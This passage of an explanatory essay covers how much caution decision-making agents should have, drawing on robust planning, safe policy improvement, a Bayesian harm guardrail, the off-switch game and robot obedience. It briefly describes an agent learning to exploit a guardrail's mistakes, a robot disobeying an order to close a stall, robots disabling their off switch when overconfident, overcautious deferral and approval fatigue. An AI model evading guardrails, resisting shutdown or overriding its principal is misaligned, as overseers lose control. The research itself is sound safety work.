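Here $u_\pi$ is the uncertainty about policy $\pi$, and its shortfall is how much worse it is than the best policy. They write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1. But raising $\alpha$ never weakens their bound, because it adds the uncertainty of one policy and subtracts the largest uncertainty of any policy. A designer who relies only on the bound will therefore always choose full pessimism, $\alpha = 1$. To justify anything less, she needs some idea of how good unfamiliar policies are likely to be.

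### How sure is sure enough?

For a yes-or-no decision, the agent has no stake to scale down, so its caution lies in how sure it must be before it acts. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of acting wrongly, $c_{FN}$ the cost of wrongly holding back, and $p$ the probability that acting is right. Acting costs $(1-p)c_{FP}$ on average and holding back costs $p\,c_{FN}$, so the agent should act when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

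Suppose a college loses £100 if it gives needless support to a student and £1,000 if it fails to help one who then drops out. It should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above 9%. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 91%.

The rule also shows which kind of miscalibration is worse. Suppose wrongly acting causes a loss of 10 and wrongly holding back causes a loss of 1. An agent that puts the chance that acting is right at 95% when it is really 80% will act, with an average regret of 1.2. An agent that puts it at 80% when it is really 95% will hold back, with an average regret of 0.45. If the losses are reversed, underestimating the chance becomes the worse error by the same margin. A calibrated agent shouldn't add a safety margin to the threshold, which already accounts for the difference in losses.

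In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models follow this rule and whether training can teach it to them. They turned records from 20 public datasets, in fields such as finance, medicine and education, into 200 short case descriptions. They first asked each model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then they gave it the same evidence and asked it to make a decision, using five pairs of costs and eight framings, such as an insurance purchase or a bet. They ran each combination twice, which gave 16,000 decisions per model for each style of prompt.

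When six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters gave short answers, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Larger models did barely better. Mentioning costs also changed the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same.

The researchers then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the action that the rule implies. This improved every model's short answers, including on five datasets not used in training. The models did worse with unfamiliar descriptions of the costs, getting 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when the whole class of description had been left out of training. Training on written-out reasoning worked best for familiar descriptions, with error rates below 2% for three models. On unfamiliar descriptions, however,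 three models did worse after this training than when they had simply been asked to reason.

In half the cases of a second experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of the same length. In those cases, the model had to name what was missing and decline to act.

| System | Correctly identifies what is missing, if anything | Wrong decisions when nothing is missing | Fully correct answers |
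|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answers | 11–43% | – | 30% at most |
| Trained, short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One trained model checks, another decides | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

Passing cases to a second model made little difference for the sixth checking model, which was the least accurate. The results suggest that small models can learn to recognise when a decision can't yet be made, and that this skill is separate from making the decision.

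Yamin and colleagues measure consistency, though, so the probabilities could still be wrong. A model that gives Burnley a 40% chance against Manchester City would learn to bet consistently on that 40%, even if that figure is too high. The error rates also combine wrongly acting with wrongly holding back, so they don't show whether the models tended to overcommit.

### Which models should count as plausible?

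A robust planner needs an uncertainty set. The usual choice is a confidence region around the estimated probabilities. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard formula for its radius. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $n$ records of an action in a given state, and an allowed failure rate of $\delta$, the probabilities for that action may change by a total of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

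Changing the confidence level has little effect on the radius. With 20 states, two actions and 100 records of each action in each state, the radius is 0.60 at 50% confidence, 0.64 at 95% and 0.70 at 99.9%. Even at 50%, the planner has to allow for 30 percentage points of probability moving from good outcomes to bad ones. The number of states matters much more, because of the term $2^S$, and so does the amount of data. Halving the radius takes four times as many records.

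Petrik and Russell argue that such sets are larger than they need to be. A confidence region gives safe estimates for every possible plan at once, but the planner needs one only for the plan it will use. If drizzle and showers are equally bad for bread sales, the baker needs a cautious estimate of the chance of rain but not of each kind of rain.

Two methods can shrink the set of models that a cautious agent plans against. The first uses a prior and Bayes' rule to find the smallest radius at which the set contains the true model with the required probability. The second also adapts the set to the value the planner places on each state. This set may leave out the true model, as long as its worst case still gives a low enough estimate of the plan's return.

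At 95% confidence, a planner's guaranteed value should be too high about 5% of the time. In simulations of a one-step problem, this never happened with confidence regions or the first Bayesian set, and it happened about 5% of the time with the second. In simulations of two full MDPs, one of them about controlling a species' population, the guaranteed value was never too high with any of the robust methods. A designer who asks for 95% safety may therefore get far more caution than she wanted. But the one-step tests drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so they don't show how those methods perform when the prior is wrong.

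Another approach is to plan with several models at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds its set of possible models from mixtures of a few candidates, such as different patterns of customer demand. The planner is only mildly cautious when the candidates are similar and becomes more cautious as they diverge. But models can give similar predictions because they share a mistake. If all the baker's models assume a single price for bread, their similar predictions don't mean she can safely bring 150 loaves.

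The designer also has to decide how much weight to give the worst model. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats ordinary, robust and percentile planning as versions of one problem that differ in how they combine a policy's values under the various models into a single score. A planner that uses the fifth percentile ignores the worst 5% of models. If the bad model had a probability of only 1%, this planner would take the earlier gamble, while a worst-case planner would not. But it would ignore the bad model even if losing meant ruin.

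### Comparing a new plan with the old one

A hospital or company usually has a policy in place and wants to know whether a new one is safe to adopt. The strict test is to adopt the new policy only if its worst case beats the old policy's best case. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which this test can reject a better policy. Both policies pass through the same state, whose outcome is uncertain, and the new policy earns 1 more before it gets there. The new policy is therefore better by 1 whatever the outcome, but its worst case can still fall below the old policy's best case.

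| | If the uncertain state turns out well | If it turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both cases. The strict test rejects it because its worse result, −9, is less than the old policy's better result, 10, although the two results can't both occur.

The remedy is to compare the policies under the same model. If $\pi_B$ is the old policy and $J(\pi,P)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, the planner solves

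$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[J(\pi,P)-J(\pi_B,P)\big]$$

This is a minimax regret rule that measures regret against the old policy. Keeping the old policy always gives zero regret, so if the true model is in the set, the solution is never worse than the old policy. It can also improve on the old policy where the model is accurate and keep it elsewhere.

Sometimes the best solution is random. If one change gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse, neither guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average gain of one half, whichever model is correct.

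The exact problem is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues use a shortcut that treats the effects of the old policy's actions as known, which is often reasonable because the old policy usually produced the data. They tested it on a simulated website and on a battery that stores energy to sell when prices rise. With little data on the website, the shortcut improved on the old policy far more than the strict test did. Trusting the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the old one. The battery results show the same pattern but average only five runs.

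This rule suits a designer who knows the fallback better than she knows the agent's errors. But it guarantees only that the new policy will be no worse than the old one, which is little help if the old one is failing.

### Why not tune the dial on test data?

Developers routinely choose settings without this theory, by trying several and keeping the one that works best on data the agent hasn't seen. This works when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. For example, a developer who overdoes best-of-$n$ sampling in a test wastes only some computing time and a few human judgements.

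Testing is much less informative about rare disasters. If a setting causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a test of 500 decisions will miss it 61% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a designer needs about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. She can't run that test if each disaster kills a patient.

A cautious setting looks worse than a bold one until a disaster happens, because caution reduces the average score in every test and its benefit appears only in the few tests that contain a disaster. Tuning on ordinary data therefore favors overcommitment. The optimizer's curse adds to this, because the best score among ten settings is probably partly due to luck.

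Recorded data doesn't include the results of actions nobody tried. Petrik and Russell note that people use fixed datasets in medicine and agriculture because experiments there are slow or expensive, which also makes it hard to check a new policy before using it. The designer has to estimate the policy's results with a model, and if that model has the same error as the agent's, the estimate will favor the policy, as it did with the straight-line model of drug doses.

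A designer can use held-out data to partly tune an agent's caution. The data can show that a setting is too bold for ordinary conditions or that extra caution greatly reduces performance. But the designer can't determine from the data how much caution to keep for conditions it doesn't include.

### Should the agent set its own limits?

An agent could measure its own uncertainty and commit less when it is less certain, but if its world model is flawed, its estimate of that uncertainty can be wrong too. For example, the baker who wrongly believes in a single price for bread becomes more certain of it every week.

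Honest errors in an agent's estimates can also lead it to set its own caution badly. The earlier gambler, who estimates a true edge of 10% at either 20% or zero, earns half the best growth rate if someone else limits him to half Kelly. If he uses his own estimate to calculate the best multiplier, he stakes 16% of his wealth whenever he bets and earns only 32% of the best rate. But if his estimates were exact, the half-Kelly limit would reduce his growth by a quarter, while he would correctly set his own multiplier at 1.

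As a compromise, the designer can fix a minimum level of doubt and let the agent calculate the rest. In the earlier shrinkage factor, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2+b^2)$, the agent can work out the standard error $s$ from its data while the designer sets the allowance $b$. If $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, an agent with a standard error of 1 multiplies its estimates by 0.44. As the data accumulate, the factor rises towards a limit of 0.8.

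An agent's caution can also vary with conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains an investment program to widen its uncertainty set in turbulent markets and narrow it in calm ones. During market declines, its annualised return was 52%, slightly above that of a similar program whose uncertainty set stayed the same size. This is weak evidence for varying the size, because the comparison rests on 129 observations and such a small difference could easily be luck.

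The threshold rule supports a tighter limit when mistakes are hard to undo. Suppose a wrong action does one unit of harm a day until someone reverses it, and wrongly holding back does one unit in total. If people can reverse the action after a day, the agent should act when it is more than 50% sure. If reversing it takes 99 days, the agent should be 99% sure. An agent that can wait and act later also loses less by holding back, which raises the threshold further.

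A separate program can enforce such limits. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The paper compares this to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. If one of them is right but nobody knows which, it is safest to go by the one who predicts the highest chance of harm. The guardrail similarly blocks an action if any plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a limit $C$.

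The guardrail ranks theories by probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Bengio and colleagues tried this on ten simulated slot machines. The agent had to work out which machine paid best, but a payout above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the payouts, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, values of $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost every action, which prevented both explosions and rewards. Values near 1 blocked little and led to frequent explosions. Raising $\alpha$ increased rewards up to a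 point, but with the loosest limit on harm, explosions eventually came early enough to reduce them.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when $C$ was 10%, because that limit applies to each action separately. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would cause an explosion in 93% of games. Keeping the risk for the whole game at 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action. So a designer who sets a limit per decision needs to know how many decisions the agent will make.

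A guardrail outside the agent has weaknesses too. Its guarantee fails if none of its theories is true, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. They also list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from a harmless action.

An agent can sometimes set its own limits well if it has something outside its world model to check against. The GPT-5.4 run that mostly bet pennies, for example, had the market's odds.

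### Asking before acting

An agent that doubts its estimates can also ask someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. If the person always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm.

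People make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, the robot thinks it is good with probability $p$, and the person misjudges it with probability $e$. Acting is worth $20p-10$ on average, and asking is worth

$$10p(1-e)-10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Asking therefore beats acting when $e < 1-p$, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it is itself. A robot that is completely sure of itself never asks anyone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a more general model, that a robot dealing with an imperfect human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

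An overconfident robot acts too boldly and asks too little. Suppose the person it can ask is wrong 10% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure when it should be 80% sure acts alone, and loses 1 unit on average compared with asking. A robot that is 80% sure when it should be 95% sure asks unnecessarily and loses 0.5 units. But if each question also takes time and attention worth 0.5 units, the overconfident robot's loss falls to 0.5 and the underconfident one's rises to 1, so asking too often becomes the worse mistake.

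Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer when it should. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a person wants from her orders. If she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model can serve her better than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys less than it should. Suppose the baker needs sleep and tells a robot to close the stall early. If the robot's model assumes she wants only more profit, it can explain the order only as a mistake, so it keeps the stall open.

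By contrast, adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model makes the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards including too many considerations rather than too few. They also suggest treating an early refusal as a sign that the model may be missing something, because a robot that acts on whatever preferences best fit the orders so far should follow nearly every first order.

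Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking a mentor with planning for the worst case. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Before acting, it also samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and estimates the value the mentor would achieve. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

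They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better. If the mentor chooses between two actions by coin toss, and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The safety result covers events that have never happened, including ones the designer can't describe. For any such event, one of the agent's possible models matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts no reward ever again. Nothing the agent sees can rule this model out while the event hasn't happened. If the model is in the agent's set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

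$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of that model. If $w$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. At the modest-sounding value of 0.95, the formula guarantees nothing.

The agent also avoids good things that have never happened, such as a new cure, unless the mentor tries them first. The theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by allowing such an enormous range of models that nobody could run the agent in full.

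Their agent asks fewer questions as it learns, but their results don't limit how many it asks in total. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer too much to be useful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks for approval on a fifth of them. At two minutes each, answering takes nearly seven hours. If the person answering starts to approve everything unread, asking only delays what the agent would have done without permission.
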